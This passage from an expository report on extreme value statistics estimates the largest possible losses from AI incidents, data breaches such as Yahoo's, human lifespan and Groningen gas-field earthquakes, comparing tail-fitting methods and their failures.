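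- Zillow, a US property company, wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021. It had bought them partly on the strength of its own price forecasts. AIID lists the case, but the role of AI is disputed, because managers' decisions to expand quickly also contributed.
- Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about $25.6 million in early 2024, after fraudsters used a video call with fake versions of its executives to deceive an employee in Hong Kong. AIID lists it, and Arup has confirmed that the fraud used fake voices and images.

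Smaller cases are easier to find. Atherton's roundup includes the case of an Ohio man who authorised $20,000 in charges after watching a fake video of Elton John. But adding such cases would not make the losses on the list comparable with one another. Knight's figure is a trading loss from a single morning, Zillow's is an accounting estimate for homes it bought over several months, and Arup's is money that thieves took.

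The formula still allows a limited calculation if we assume that the missing entries are documented losses, all smaller than Arup's. The fourth-largest loss would then be below $25.6 million, so the estimate could exceed the largest loss by at most 0.585 × $25.6 million, or about $15 million. That limit is enough to show how the estimate would respond to changes in the list, whatever the missing values were.

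| List | Largest loss ($ million) | Range of possible estimates ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| All three large losses | 460 | 460–475 |
| Zillow's losses over two quarters count as one event | 544–569 | 544–584 |
| Without conventional software | 304 | 304–319 |
| Without disputed AI roles | 460 | 460–475 |
| Without either | 26 | 26–41 |

The second row adds the $240 million to $265 million that Zillow expected to lose in the following quarter. Whether the two losses belong to the same event is an accounting question, but combining them would make Zillow's loss the largest on the list.

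The missing values could move the estimate by no more than $15 million in any row, whereas excluding both Knight and Zillow would cut it by more than 90%. An insurer covering deepfake fraud might well exclude both, since neither involved fraud, but one covering any failure of automated decisions would want to keep them. The gap rule would give the second insurer a ceiling of about $616 million. That is further from the record than the k = 3 estimate is, but still far closer to the record than to the first insurer's figure.

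Adding more small frauds to the data would do little to improve these estimates. Better information about the few largest losses would help more, especially about what the software contributed and which losses belong to the same event. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and that they pool public and private data in a shared incident database. If each report also broke the loss down by date and cause, an analyst could apply one definition of an event to every case.

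## An estimated maximum size for data breaches, and the breach that exceeded it

Data breaches are much better documented than AI incidents. All 50 US states require organisations to report breaches, and the size of a breach is the number of records leaked, such as names, passwords or card numbers. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) uses these counts to estimate that the largest possible breach is about 200 million records. Hackers had already stolen data on 3 billion Yahoo accounts, but the public didn't know that yet.

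### How the study tested for a maximum

Wheatley and colleagues merged the two largest public databases of breaches and kept the events at companies, universities, hospitals and other organisations in any country. They found 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. These accounted for less than a tenth of the events but over 99% of the leaked records.

Wheatley and colleagues then fitted a GPD to the natural logarithm of breach size. A power law with no upper limit has ξ = 0 on that scale, so a clearly negative estimate means that very large breaches are rarer than a power law predicts, and possibly that their size has a limit. They tried thresholds from 1.8 million to 20 million records and chose 5.4 million (15.5 on the logarithmic scale), the lowest at which the estimated maximum was roughly stable. Fifty breaches exceeded that threshold.

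Assuming a constant maximum, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a scale of 2.24 and ξ = −0.61. The endpoint on the log scale is then 15.5 + 2.24/0.61 = 19.17, and e^19.17 is about 210 million records. They also tried two versions in which the scale, and therefore the maximum, grows over time. The last two columns below are calculated from their rounded parameters.

| How the maximum behaves | ξ (standard error) | Log-likelihood | Maximum in April 2015 | Maximum in April 2020 |
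|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.61 (0.18) | −60 | 210 million | 210 million |
| Grows exponentially | −0.65 (0.15) | −57 | 430 million | 1.7 billion |
| Grows as a power of time | −0.78 (0.15) | −56 | 240 million | 360 million |

A higher log-likelihood means a better fit, and Wheatley and colleagues preferred the last version. In it, the maximum grows in proportion to about t^0.84, where t is the number of years since the start of 2007. This version gives their two main results, a current maximum of about 200 million records and growth of 50% over the next five years.

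Exponential growth fits almost as well, but it gives a maximum nearly twice as high in 2015 and almost five times as high in 2020. Fifty breaches are barely enough to distinguish the two growth curves, so the forecast depends largely on which one the analyst picks.

### How strong the evidence was

There was good evidence that the largest breaches are rarer than an ordinary power law predicts. Wheatley and colleagues fitted two power laws to all 619 breaches, one with a maximum size and one without. The one without a maximum (α = 0.51) predicts that about ten of the 619 would exceed the largest known breach, of about 152 million records. None did, and the comparison favoured a maximum with a p-value of about one in ten million.

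The value of the limit was much less certain. All three estimates of ξ are below −1/2, where the usual standard errors are not valid, and at higher thresholds the estimates fell below −1. At those thresholds the estimated maximum stayed close to the largest breach, which Wheatley and colleagues took as a sign that breaches had already reached the limit. A sharp cut-off would produce that pattern, but so would the failure of maximum likelihood when ξ is below −1.

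The evidence that the maximum was growing is also mixed. The growth was highly significant judging by the standard errors (p-values of 0.001 or less), but borderline judging by how much including it improved the model's fit (p = 0.08 for exponential growth and 0.05 for growth as a power of time).

Even if the standard errors are accurate, they allow for far larger breaches. In the version with a constant maximum, the 95% interval for ξ extends to −0.26. At that value, if the scale changes to keep the average excess the same, the maximum is near 5 billion records. The same rough calculation for the preferred version gives about 900 million.

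Another weakness was that nearly 40% of the events had no known size. Wheatley and colleagues could not fill these gaps, so they left the events out and called the result optimistic. Leaving them out did little harm if they were mostly small, but a single missing breach of more than 200 million records would have refuted the estimated maximum.

### Two thefts from Yahoo

On 22 September 2016, Yahoo disclosed in its *Notice of Data Breach* that someone had stolen data on at least 500 million accounts in late 2014. On 14 December 2016, it announced a separate theft, in August 2013, of data on more than 1 billion accounts. It raised that figure to 3 billion in October 2017. According to Fortune (2017), each of the three figures was the largest known for a data breach when Yahoo announced it.

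Both thefts happened during the period the study covered. The larger one was 15 times the estimated maximum and took place more than two years before Wheatley and colleagues published their estimate.

The two thefts were missing from the databases for different reasons. According to the US financial regulator, the SEC (2018), Yahoo's security team learned of the 2014 theft within days, but the company did not tell investors until 2016. Yahoo discovered the 2013 theft only after law enforcement passed on files that a third party claimed were Yahoo user data, and in December 2016 the company still could not identify the intrusion. Stricter disclosure rules might have brought the 2014 theft into the study, but could not have brought in the 2013 one.

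For almost ten months after the second theft became public, the estimate of its size was too low. Zacharia (2017), Verizon's chief privacy officer, told a US Senate committee that Yahoo had first estimated that the theft affected more than 1 billion of its roughly 3 billion accounts. After Verizon bought the business, it received new information from a third party and concluded that the theft had affected all of them.

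A maximum that grows over time is hard to refute, because an analyst can attribute any larger breach to growth. But growth cannot explain the Yahoo thefts, even if both are dated to 2016, when they were reported, as Wheatley and colleagues' method would have done. By their formula, the maximum was still below 300 million in September 2016 and would take more than 150 years to reach 3 billion.

Wheatley and colleagues had warned in 2016 that their limit might not be entirely valid, because extreme value theory cannot account for an unobserved class of much larger events, which they call "Dragon-Kings". Their example was Facebook, which held data on 1.4 billion users, seven times their estimated maximum, and they pointed out that nobody could rule out a massive attack on such a company.

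The error greatly affects the estimated average size of a breach as well as the estimated maximum. All the study's estimates of α are below 1, so the mean would be infinite without a limit and depends heavily on where the limit is set. With α = 0.47 and a limit of 152 million records, the expected size of a breach above 50,000 records is 3.1 million. Raising the limit to 3 billion increases it to about 15 million. The preferred model also predicted that breaches reported in 2016 would total about 600 million records, with a standard deviation of about 250 million. The two breaches Yahoo announced that year totaled more than 1.5 billion.

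### The 2019 follow-up

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) returned to the subject in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, using US breaches from 2005 to September 2017, the largest of which involved 3 billion records. They separated hacks by outsiders from insider thefts, accidental disclosures and lost or stolen devices, and found that only the hacks were clearly getting larger. This may help explain why another 2016 study, by Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, found no such trend in breaches generally.

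For hacks since 2014, they compared an unlimited power law, a power law truncated at a maximum, and a lognormal distribution, which also has no maximum. The truncated power law and the lognormal fitted about equally well. For the 47 hacks of more than a million records, their log-likelihoods were −87 and −89. Only the unlimited power law, at −90, was significantly worse (p < 0.01). Very large breaches are therefore rarer than an unlimited power law predicts, but the data can't show whether they stop at some size or keep getting rarer.

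The lognormal suggests another explanation for the 2016 result. On a logarithmic scale, a lognormal becomes a bell curve, for which a GPD fit tends to give a misleading negative ξ. This can't be the whole explanation, because ξ should then move towards zero as the threshold rises, but in the 2016 study it fell from −0.36 at the lowest threshold to below −1 at the highest.

The evidence for a limit was also weaker in the newer data. The earlier power law predicted about ten breaches larger than the largest one observed. For the 167 hacks since 2014 that exposed more than 25,000 records, a power law with no upper limit (α = 0.35) predicts only about three breaches of more than 3 billion records, and the chance of seeing none is about 6%. The smaller sample may explain part of the difference.

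In their 2019 study, Wheatley and colleagues put the maximum in the tens of billions of records, but they did not estimate that figure from the data. They set the limit of the truncated power law at 3 billion, the size of the largest hack in their data, and assumed a limit of 10 billion in their forecast for late 2018. For a comparison with the period around the start of 2013, they assumed 1 billion. That is five times the 2016 study's estimate for 2015, but a third of the number of records hackers took from Yahoo in August 2013.

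They also examined how long breaches take to enter a database. Half of the breaches that one database added in late 2012 had happened within the previous 49 days, but a tenth were more than 570 days old. They found no apparent link between a breach's size and its delay, but even one large breach that is added late can make an estimate of the maximum wrong.

### The largest totals by 2026

Some totals reported by 2026 are far above 3 billion, but they come from collections of earlier leaks. *Experts warn "colossal" breach exposes 24 billion records including personal info* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an exposed database of 24 billion records gathered from leaks across the web. A similar collection that came to light in January 2024 held more than 26 billion. *Two Database Leaks Expose More Than 3.5 Billion Records* (Gonzales, November 2026) reports on two unrelated databases that together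 exposed more than 3.5 billion records. *Changing Your Password May Not Save Your Gmail* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covers a database of nearly 2 billion login records, which may be one of those two.

In 2019 Wheatley and colleagues did not count collections of already leaked data as breaches. The rule is sensible, because otherwise the same password would count again each time someone copied it into a new collection, but it can change the maximum a lot. In August 2014 a security firm reported that hackers had amassed 1.2 billion stolen logins from about 420,000 websites. If this were one breach, it would be six times the maximum estimated in 2016. But the average is fewer than 3,000 logins per website, far below the study's cut-off of 50,000.

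The number of records can also be much larger than the number of people. Lawsuits allege that hackers took 2.9 billion records from the data broker National Public Data in 2024, about people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Those countries have fewer than half a billion inhabitants, so the records must include many people several times. An insurer that pays for each person notified would need a maximum based on people rather than records.

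### A ceiling based on the data held

One good argument for a finite maximum doesn't depend on fitting a tail. A breach can't expose more records than an organisation holds, so the largest existing store of data limits the size of a breach at any one organisation. Wheatley and colleagues made this argument in 2019, and the Yahoo theft fits it. Anyone who knew in 2013 that Yahoo had about 3 billion accounts could have set that number as the ceiling for a theft there, and the theft affected all of them.

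The analyst has to count accounts rather than people, though. Many of Yahoo's 3 billion accounts were probably duplicates or no longer in use, since the world had about 3.5 billion internet users in 2016.

A few large web companies hold much of the exposed data. In the 2019 study, about five of the roughly 135 US breaches of more than 10,000 records each year were at these companies, but those breaches contained about 70% of the records. Their median breach was 6 million records, compared with 60,000 for other non-financial businesses. The number of accounts a web company has is therefore a much better guide to its largest possible breach than hundreds of breaches at hospitals and schools.

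This argument also explains why the maximum should grow, since companies keep collecting more data and putting it into larger stores. In 2016 Wheatley and colleagues found that the largest breaches grew with the victim's market value, roughly in proportion to market value raised to the power 0.66, and levelled off for companies worth more than $10 billion. They suggested that the size of a company's largest unit may matter most, because different units often run separate computer systems. If so, a company can lower its maximum by splitting its data among systems that an attacker has to break into separately, and Wheatley and colleagues suggested this kind of decentralisation for large organisations as a way to prevent the biggest breaches.

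An insurer could set a ceiling for each client by asking how many records it holds and how it divides them among systems. A ceiling for all clients together is harder to set, because an attack on a shared supplier can reach many of them at once. That ceiling may also be too high to be useful. Media reports suggest that extreme breaches cost $1 to $5 per record, and at that rate a breach of 10 billion records would cost $10 billion to $50 billion.

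### Exposure to AI

The equivalent for AI is the set of people, accounts and systems that a model can affect, and this exposure is growing quickly. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly chatbot users in the United States increased about sevenfold in two years, whereas the 2016 breach study expected its maximum to grow by only half in five years. A correct estimate of the worst possible incident from AI systems of two or three years ago could therefore be far too low for current ones.

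For some AI harms, the exposure can be counted. Gonzales (2026), in *Denmark Data Breach Exposes 8.8M People*, covered a breach in which the attack code was reportedly AI-generated. The number of people affected exceeds Denmark's population of about six million, possibly because official registers can keep entries for people who have died or moved abroad. The right ceiling for this breach would have been the number of entries in the register rather than the population.

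Other AI harm has no fixed number of items to count. A thief can copy only the records that exist, but a model can keep generating harmful material for as long as people use it, as Grok did with sexualised images. The total depends mostly on how fast the model generates the material and how soon someone stops it. A useful ceiling on deaths would require counting the people a particular system could endanger, which is very hard for a general-purpose model because its developer can't list everything people might use it for.

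A ceiling based on exposure is most practical where a company controls what its AI system can reach. For example, an AI agent with access to 40,000 customer files can leak at most 40,000 as long as its access controls work. Regulators could require companies to keep an up-to-date record of these permissions. This would give a ceiling for direct leaks from each deployment, even for a new kind of system with no past incidents.

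## Whether human lifespan has a limit

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether human lifespan has an upper limit, using data far better than any record of AI incidents. Every observation is a person's age at death, and researchers have checked many of the highest ages against birth records and other documents. The oldest person whose age they have confirmed, Jeanne Calment of France, died in 1997 aged 122 years and 164 days.

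The two sides disagree about the shape of the tail. One side finds ξ clearly below zero, which puts lifespan in the Weibull domain and implies an age that nobody can exceed. The other finds ξ close to zero after about age 109, so remaining lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, which belongs to the Gumbel domain and has no endpoint. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) still describes the existence of a fixed individual maximum as unresolved.

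### The case for a limit

The best-known claim of a limit is in Dong, Milholland and Vijg's *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (2016). They found that gains in survival tail off after age 100, and that the age at death of the world's oldest person had not risen since the 1990s, with the highest age each year levelling off at around 115. They regarded Calment as a statistical outlier, according to Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Maximum Human Lifespan Has Already Been Reached, Einstein Researchers Conclude*.

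If the highest age at death stops rising, that is only weak evidence of a limit, because the highest age also depends on how many people are in the data. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, pointed out that the data came from four countries whose records covered different years, so the number of recorded deaths of supercentenarians (people aged 110 or more) varied from almost none in some years to 42 in others. The highest age fell after 1995 as the number of recorded deaths fell.

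Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, replied that supercentenarian deaths had jumped from 5 to 35 a year in the early 1990s, while the maximum age predicted by Rootzén and Zholud's model had barely changed. But with an exponential tail, the maximum should rise this slowly as deaths increase. If people who reach 110 live another 1.35 years on average, the oldest of five will typically reach about 113, and the oldest of 35 about 115.6. Milholland and colleagues also looked at countries separately. The trend in the highest age weakened in England and Wales and turned negative in France, but continued upwards in the United States. They gave no significance tests for these changes, and yearly maxima from one country are noisy.

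Other critics found errors in the calculations. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, attributed the result to uneven sample sizes, rounding errors and the use of log(0) instead of log(1). The Scientist's *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested* reported formal rebuttals by five research groups in June 2017.

Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan made a stronger case in *Limits to human life span through extreme value theory* (2019), because they estimated the endpoint directly. They used the deaths of about 285,000 Dutch residents aged 92 or more between 1986 and 2015, and found "compelling statistical evidence" of a limit for both sexes, with no trend over the 30 years. Tilburg University (2017) gave the estimated limits as 115.7 years for women and 114.1 for men. These are averages of yearly estimates, and Milholland and colleagues report that the highest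 were about 124 and 125. Calment lived nearly seven years past 115.7, so that figure could at most be a limit for Dutch women.

Einmahl and colleagues used thousands of deaths, not just those of the few oldest people, and saw this as an advantage. The large sample makes the estimate of ξ precise. But 97% of the people in their data died at 101 or younger, so the estimated limit depends on mortality following the same pattern at 115 as at 95.

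### The case for an exponential tail

Rootzén and Zholud used only people who had reached 110. Their data came from the International Database on Longevity, whose contributors check younger and older supercentenarians with equal effort. A list that favoured record-holders would make the tail look too long. They estimated ξ at −0.03 from 566 validated lifetimes, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.06. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1.34 years fitted survival past 110 well, which gives a supercentenarian about a 47% chance of surviving another year, whether aged 110 or 115. They found no detectable difference between women and men, between regions, or between earlier and later deaths.

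Belzile and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,038 supercentenarians from a later version of the database and estimated ξ at −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05). The interval doesn't rule out a limit, because if ξ were −0.07, the endpoint would be about 131 years.

Larger samples are available for people who reached 105. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Human mortality at extreme age*, analysed records from Italy and France and raised the threshold a year at a time:

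| Threshold age | People (Italy) | ξ (standard error) | People (France) | ξ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 3,836 | −0.05 (0.02) | 9,835 | −0.06 (0.01) |
| 106 | 1,874 | −0.07 (0.03) | 5,034 | −0.04 (0.01) |
| 107 | 947 | −0.02 (0.04) | 2,472 | −0.04 (0.02) |
| 108 | 415 | −0.01 (0.06) | 1,210 | −0.02 (0.03) |
| 109 | 198 | 0.03 (0.09) | 550 | 0.02 (0.05) |
| 110 | 88 | 0.12 (0.17) | 240 | 0.05 (0.07) |

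At 105, lifespan appears to have a limit in the 130s in both countries. By 109, the estimates of ξ are slightly positive, but far too uncertain to show that ξ is above zero.

Milholland and colleagues object that failing to reject ξ = 0 does not prove that ξ = 0. Mortality rises throughout adult life, so they think the starting assumption should be that it keeps rising. Villavicencio and Aburto (2018), in *Does the risk of death continue to rise among supercentenarians?*, argue that nobody has proved a rise after 110 and that the burden of proof is on those who claim one.

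In a 2020 study, Belzile and colleagues simulated lifetimes with a known limit and counted how often a test on the combined Italian, French and international data would detect it. The test had a 96% chance of detecting a limit at 125 years, 80% at 130 and 64% at 135. With the Italian data alone, the chance was only 46% even at 125. The combined data are therefore good evidence against a limit of 125 years, but the test could easily miss a limit of 140.

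### Why a low threshold gives a finite estimate

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of threshold. Demographers call the death rate at an exact age the force of mortality. Under a GPD, the force of mortality y years above the threshold is

h(y) = 1/(σ + ξy).

The reciprocal of the death rate, σ + ξy, is a straight line with slope ξ. If mortality is rising near the threshold, the line slopes downwards and eventually reaches zero. At that age the death rate is infinite, so under the fitted curve nobody can live longer.

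Suppose the death rate is 0.5 per year at age 100 and 0.6 at age 102. The reciprocal falls from 2.0 to 1.67, and a straight line through those points reaches zero at age 112. If the death rate instead levels off at 0.7, the reciprocal stops falling at 1.43 and there is no limit. Data from ages 100 to 102 can't distinguish these cases, but a GPD fitted to them always extends the straight line and so gives a limit of 112.

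Whether a model puts a finite limit on lifespan depends largely on its formula. According to Belzile and colleagues, mortality rises until at least age 105, so a GPD fitted mainly to people around 100 necessarily gives a finite limit. The Gompertz distribution, in which the death rate rises exponentially with age, gives no finite limit when fitted to the same data.

In a reanalysis of the Dutch data, estimates of ξ rose steadily with the threshold. A single GPD could be rejected for all ages above 98 or above 101, but not above 104. The same study also combined data from several countries. With a threshold of 105, the estimated limit was about 135 years, with a 95% interval from 131 to 143. At 108, it was about 147, with an interval from 133 to more than 180. At 110, the estimate was above 180, if finite, and the interval had no apparent upper end.

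A higher threshold discards data, so the intervals would widen even if there were a real limit. But the estimated limit also rose by decades, which suggests that the lower thresholds were misleading. The lower end of the interval hardly moved, so the finding that any limit lies beyond about 130 years is much more secure than any estimate of the limit.

Japan is a partial exception. Its data gave finite estimates at every threshold from 100 to 116, and at the 108 threshold it was the only country whose interval ended below 180 years. But nobody had individually validated the Japanese ages, and the intervals at high thresholds were very wide.

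### How calendar dates cut off the sample

A database that includes only people who died between two dates usually overrepresents short lifetimes, which makes the tail look too short. For example, if the end date is December 31, 1999, a woman who turned 110 at the start of 1998 appears only if she died within two years. If half of supercentenarians survive each year, a quarter of such women are missing.

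Rootzén and Zholud corrected for this by dividing the probability of each recorded lifetime by the probability that it would fall within the recording period. For the woman in the example, the divisor is 0.75. More generally, if someone turned 110 at date t, before the recording period opened at b, and the period closed at e, a remaining lifetime x contributes

f(x) / [F(e − t) − F(b − t)]

to the likelihood, where f is the density of remaining lifetimes and F their distribution function. For someone who turned 110 after the opening date, the second term in the brackets is zero.

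The correction can change whether the fit implies a limit. A GPD fitted to 64 Japanese supercentenarians gave a limit of 116.0 years without the correction and no limit with it (estimated ξ = 0.15), although 64 people are too few to show that ξ is positive. In France, the uncorrected fit instead made the tail look too long. This can happen because people who turned 110 before the opening date appear in the data only if they were still alive then, so long lives are overrepresented.

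Einmahl and colleagues grouped deaths by calendar year and did not make this correction. The number of very old people was growing, so each year's deaths included too many people who had only recently reached the threshold.

### The estimate for supercentenarian women

Fraga Alves and colleagues applied their general endpoint estimator, which doesn't use ξ, to 1,272 supercentenarian women who died between 1986 and 2012. Using roughly the 490 highest ages, they estimated the limit at 122.9 years, only half a year above Calment's age. The moment estimator gave 128.3 years and the GPD gave 135.6. The general estimator tends to stay close to the largest observation, so its lower figure is not independent evidence that Calment nearly reached the limit.

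They also gave an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 133.2 years, which they calculated as if their moment estimate, ξ = −0.087, were exact. The GPD estimate from the same ages was −0.059, and with 487 exceedances its 95% interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.02. An upper bound that allowed for this uncertainty would be infinite.

Their GPD estimates varied widely with the threshold:

| Threshold age | Women | ξ | Estimated limit (years) |
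|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,272 | −0.061 | 135 |
| 111 | 639 | −0.078 | 131 |
| 112 | 338 | −0.045 | 142 |
| 113 | 164 | −0.016 | 191 |
| 114 | 82 | 0.170 | None |

Fraga Alves and colleagues concluded that the tail was in the Weibull domain, but although their Greenwood test rejected the Gumbel domain, two other tests did not. Their data came from the Gerontology Research Group, which validates ages but has no fixed plan for finding people. Belzile and colleagues consider that list unsuitable for statistical analysis, because people with exceptional ages may be more likely to appear on it. Fraga Alves and colleagues also did not correct for the dates of death.

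### A new estimate from Belgium and the Netherlands

The newest evidence for a limit avoids one of the two technical problems by correcting for the way calendar dates cut off the sample. *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (Robben and Kleinow, 2026) used population registers for 1995 to 2022. With an age threshold of 100, it estimated ξ at −0.135 (−0.146 to −0.125) from 22,170 people in Belgium and −0.114 (−0.125 to −0.103) from 26,945 people in the Netherlands.

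These intervals are narrow, but they measure only sampling error, not the error from a low threshold. Fewer than 3% of the people in either sample reached 106. Robben and Kleinow tried thresholds from 98 to 102 and found that ξ was negative each time, though it rose slightly with the threshold. They did not test the ages at which Belzile and colleagues found that mortality levels off.

They also found that the limit differs between groups. The estimate was 115.6 years for widowed Belgian women who lived in care homes or other institutions at 100, 120.7 for those who lived alone, and 123.3 for women who lived alone and had never married. Living alone at 100 is partly a sign of good health, so the living arrangement may not be the cause of the difference. The median estimate was about 117.6 years in both countries, but the limit for a whole population would be at least as high as the limit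 for its longest-lived group.

Differences between groups could also explain why mortality seems to level off. Frail people die first, so the survivors increasingly come from healthier groups, and the overall death rate can flatten while it rises within every group. By Robben and Kleinow's formula, a widowed Belgian woman who lived alone at 100 has a death rate of about 0.69 per year at 110. This is almost exactly the constant rate of 0.7 that Belzile and colleagues found in Italy and France after age 108. The two models diverge only later, when her fitted rate reaches 1.3 at 115, but Rootzén and Zholud's sample had only ten people who lived beyond that age.

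Rootzén and Zholud doubt this explanation. They argue that the mix of frail and healthy people should differ between countries and periods, so mortality after 110 should differ too, but they found no such differences. However, each comparison included only a few hundred people, so they could have missed modest differences.

### A limit in practice

Milholland and colleagues also have a reply that doesn't depend on ξ. They argue that even if the other side is right, the chance of surviving far beyond 120 is so small that it acts as a limit. If a supercentenarian has an even chance of surviving each year, a 110-year-old's chance of reaching 150 is 1 in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. They propose the term "effective limit" for the age at which the chance of survival falls below a chosen value, ε. Dong and colleagues had put the chance of anyone passing 125 in a given year below 1 in 10,000, so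 with that ε the effective limit is 125.

Milholland and colleagues see little difference between this and Rootzén and Zholud's forecast that the record for 2018 to 2042 would probably fall between 119 and 128. But the implied probabilities differ. Under Rootzén and Zholud's model and their two forecasts of the number of supercentenarians, the average chance of someone passing 125 in a given year is between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 100. The difference would matter to an insurer who had promised to pay out if anyone reached 125, but not much to a pension fund.

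The argument is persuasive for lifespans because the effective limit depends only weakly on ε, whereas with a heavy tail the limit depends on ε very strongly. The next table compares Rootzén and Zholud's exponential distribution with a hypothetical power law for losses above $1 million, with α = 1.

| Chance that one case exceeds the level | Age of a supercentenarian | Loss from an incident |
|---|---|---|
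| 1 in 100 | 116 | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 122 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 129 | $1 trillion |

Making the event a hundred times rarer adds about six years to the age but multiplies the loss by 100. Similarly, ten times as many supercentenarians would raise the effective limit by about three years, while ten times as many incidents would raise the loss tenfold. Errors in the fitted tail also matter more for the loss than for the age. If α were 0.8, the last loss in the table would be about $32 trillion. An insurer could still choose an ε and hold enough capital to cover the corresponding loss, but a slightly more cautious choice could make the risk uninsurable.

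Whether the argument applies to an AI incident depends on how the harm grows. Suppose a faulty AI agent loses $1,000 a day, and its operator has an even chance each day of noticing and stopping it. The chance that the loss exceeds $40,000 is then about one in a trillion, so the loss has a limit in practice. If the total loss doubles every day instead, the chance of reaching a given loss halves each time that loss doubles, which gives a power law with α = 1. The agent still has only about a one in a million chance of running for 20 days, but by then the loss would be about $1 billion unless something else, such as the balance of its account, had stopped it first.

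## The largest possible earthquake at the Groningen gas field

Groningen, a province in the north of the Netherlands, lies above one of the largest gas fields in the world, and extracting the gas has caused earthquakes. As with AI, human activity created the hazard and kept changing it. But at Groningen there is a physical limit to how large an earthquake can be, and researchers have spent about three decades trying to estimate it.

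### Why a limit exists

The gas lies about 3 km down in porous sandstone, which compacts as the gas comes out. This usually happens gradually, but near a fault the layers can compact unevenly and cause an earthquake. An earthquake's magnitude depends largely on how much of the fault slips. Beirlant and colleagues point out that magnitudes must have an upper limit because faults have a finite size.

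Boitz, Langenbruch and Shapiro (2024), in *Production-induced seismicity indicates a low risk of strong earthquakes*, calculated a limit from the shape of the reservoir. They assumed that each rupture is roughly round, slopes at 60 degrees and stays inside the sandstone, which is about 150 metres thick in the south-east of the field and nearly 300 in the north-west. After allowing for the offset between the two sides of a fault, they found that the longest possible rupture is about 200 metres in the south-east and 500 in the north-west. The maximum magnitude is then 2.6 to 3.3 in the south-east and 3.5 to 4.1 in the north-west, depending on how much stress the earthquake releases. The largest recorded earthquakes also get stronger from south-east to north-west, which supports the calculation.

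This limit of about magnitude 4 doesn't apply if gas extraction triggers a natural fault that extends beyond the reservoir. Boitz and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their model implies that Groningen would already have had several earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more if it had such faults. Their absence is reasonable evidence, but its strength depends on how well the model predicts the rate of triggering. A limit on what an AI agent can reach has a similar weakness, because it doesn't cover harm that spreads beyond the systems the developer considered.

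The authorities needed to estimate the maximum magnitude because it is an input to the official risk analysis, which calculates the risk to people in each building, according to *Does the Logic Tree Hide the Forest?*. By 2014 the field's operator, NAM, had paid about €200 million to compensate for damaged houses, and several thousand houses needed reinforcement. Too high an estimate could also cost the Dutch state money, since it typically received 70% of the field's profits.

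### The official estimates

The Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute (KNMI) estimated the maximum possible magnitude at 3.3 in 1995, then raised it to 3.8 in 1998 and 3.9 in 2004. Earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 in 2006 and 3.6 in 2012 exceeded the first estimate but not the later ones. The 2012 earthquake, near the village of Huizinge on 16 August, is the largest so far, and the damage it caused made it much more urgent to know how large an earthquake the field could produce.

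In January 2013 the Dutch mining regulator concluded that the earthquake record alone was not enough to determine the maximum magnitude, which might be above 3.9. According to *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*, this conclusion was uncontroversial. The regulator also proposed cutting annual production to 12 billion cubic metres, which its model suggested would prevent all earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more. NAM disputed the model and replied that only ending production would prevent them.

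In March 2016, 36 experts met in Amsterdam to discuss the field's maximum earthquake magnitude (DeDontney, Gans and colleagues, 2016, *Maximum Magnitude of Induced Earthquakes in the Groningen Gas Field*). Their estimates ranged from 3.8 to 5.0. They found no evidence that the field could trigger much stronger earthquakes on natural faults, but thought one could reach at most 7.25. A second workshop in 2022 led to a probability distribution for the maximum, ranging from 4.0 to 6.5, which *Integrating experts’ belief in upper tail inference* (Yue, Tawn and colleagues, 2025) reproduces. The distribution put about two-thirds of the probability on a maximum of 4.0 or 4.5, and only 0.5% on 6.5.

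These differences are larger than they look, because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Each additional unit means about 32 times as much energy (10^1.5).

| Magnitude | Where the figure comes from | Energy compared with Huizinge |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | KNMI estimate, 1995 | 0.35 |
| 3.6 | Huizinge earthquake, 2012 | 1 |
| 3.9 | KNMI estimate, 2004 | 2.8 |
| 5.0 | Top of the experts' range, 2016 | 130 |
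| 6.5 | Top of the experts' distribution, 2022 | 22,000 |
| 7.25 | Limit for a triggered natural fault, 2016 | 300,000 |

Damage also depends on depth, soil and buildings, so it is not proportional to energy. But an earthquake near the top of the 2016 range could be deadly. In 2011 groundwater extraction caused a shallow magnitude 5.1 earthquake at Lorca in Spain that killed nine people and did significant damage.

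### An estimate from the earthquake record

Beirlant and colleagues tried to estimate the maximum magnitude from the earthquakes alone. They used KNMI's record of 286 earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more in the Groningen area from December 1986 to the end of 2016. KNMI rounds magnitudes to one decimal, so many were tied. To break the ties, Beirlant and colleagues added a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to each tied value, then kept the 250 magnitudes that were still at least 1.5.

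Their analysis suggested that the magnitudes follow a truncated version of the Gutenberg-Richter law. In its original form, this law says that magnitudes have an exponential tail with no upper limit. If T is the maximum, the truncated version gives the chance that an earthquake above 1.5 exceeds magnitude m as

[e^(−β(m − 1.5)) − e^(−β(T − 1.5))] / [1 − e^(−β(T − 1.5))], for m between 1.5 and T.

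At Groningen, β is about 2.12, so earthquakes become about eight times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude, as long as they are well below the maximum. Their energy follows a truncated power law, with a tail so heavy that the average energy would be infinite without a maximum magnitude.

Beirlant and colleagues applied nine methods, which gave maximum magnitudes from 3.61 to 3.78. The gap rule, for example, gave 3.70. They calculated upper confidence bounds for four of the methods:

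| Method | Estimated maximum | 90% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated Pareto, fitted to energy | 3.75 | 3.98 |
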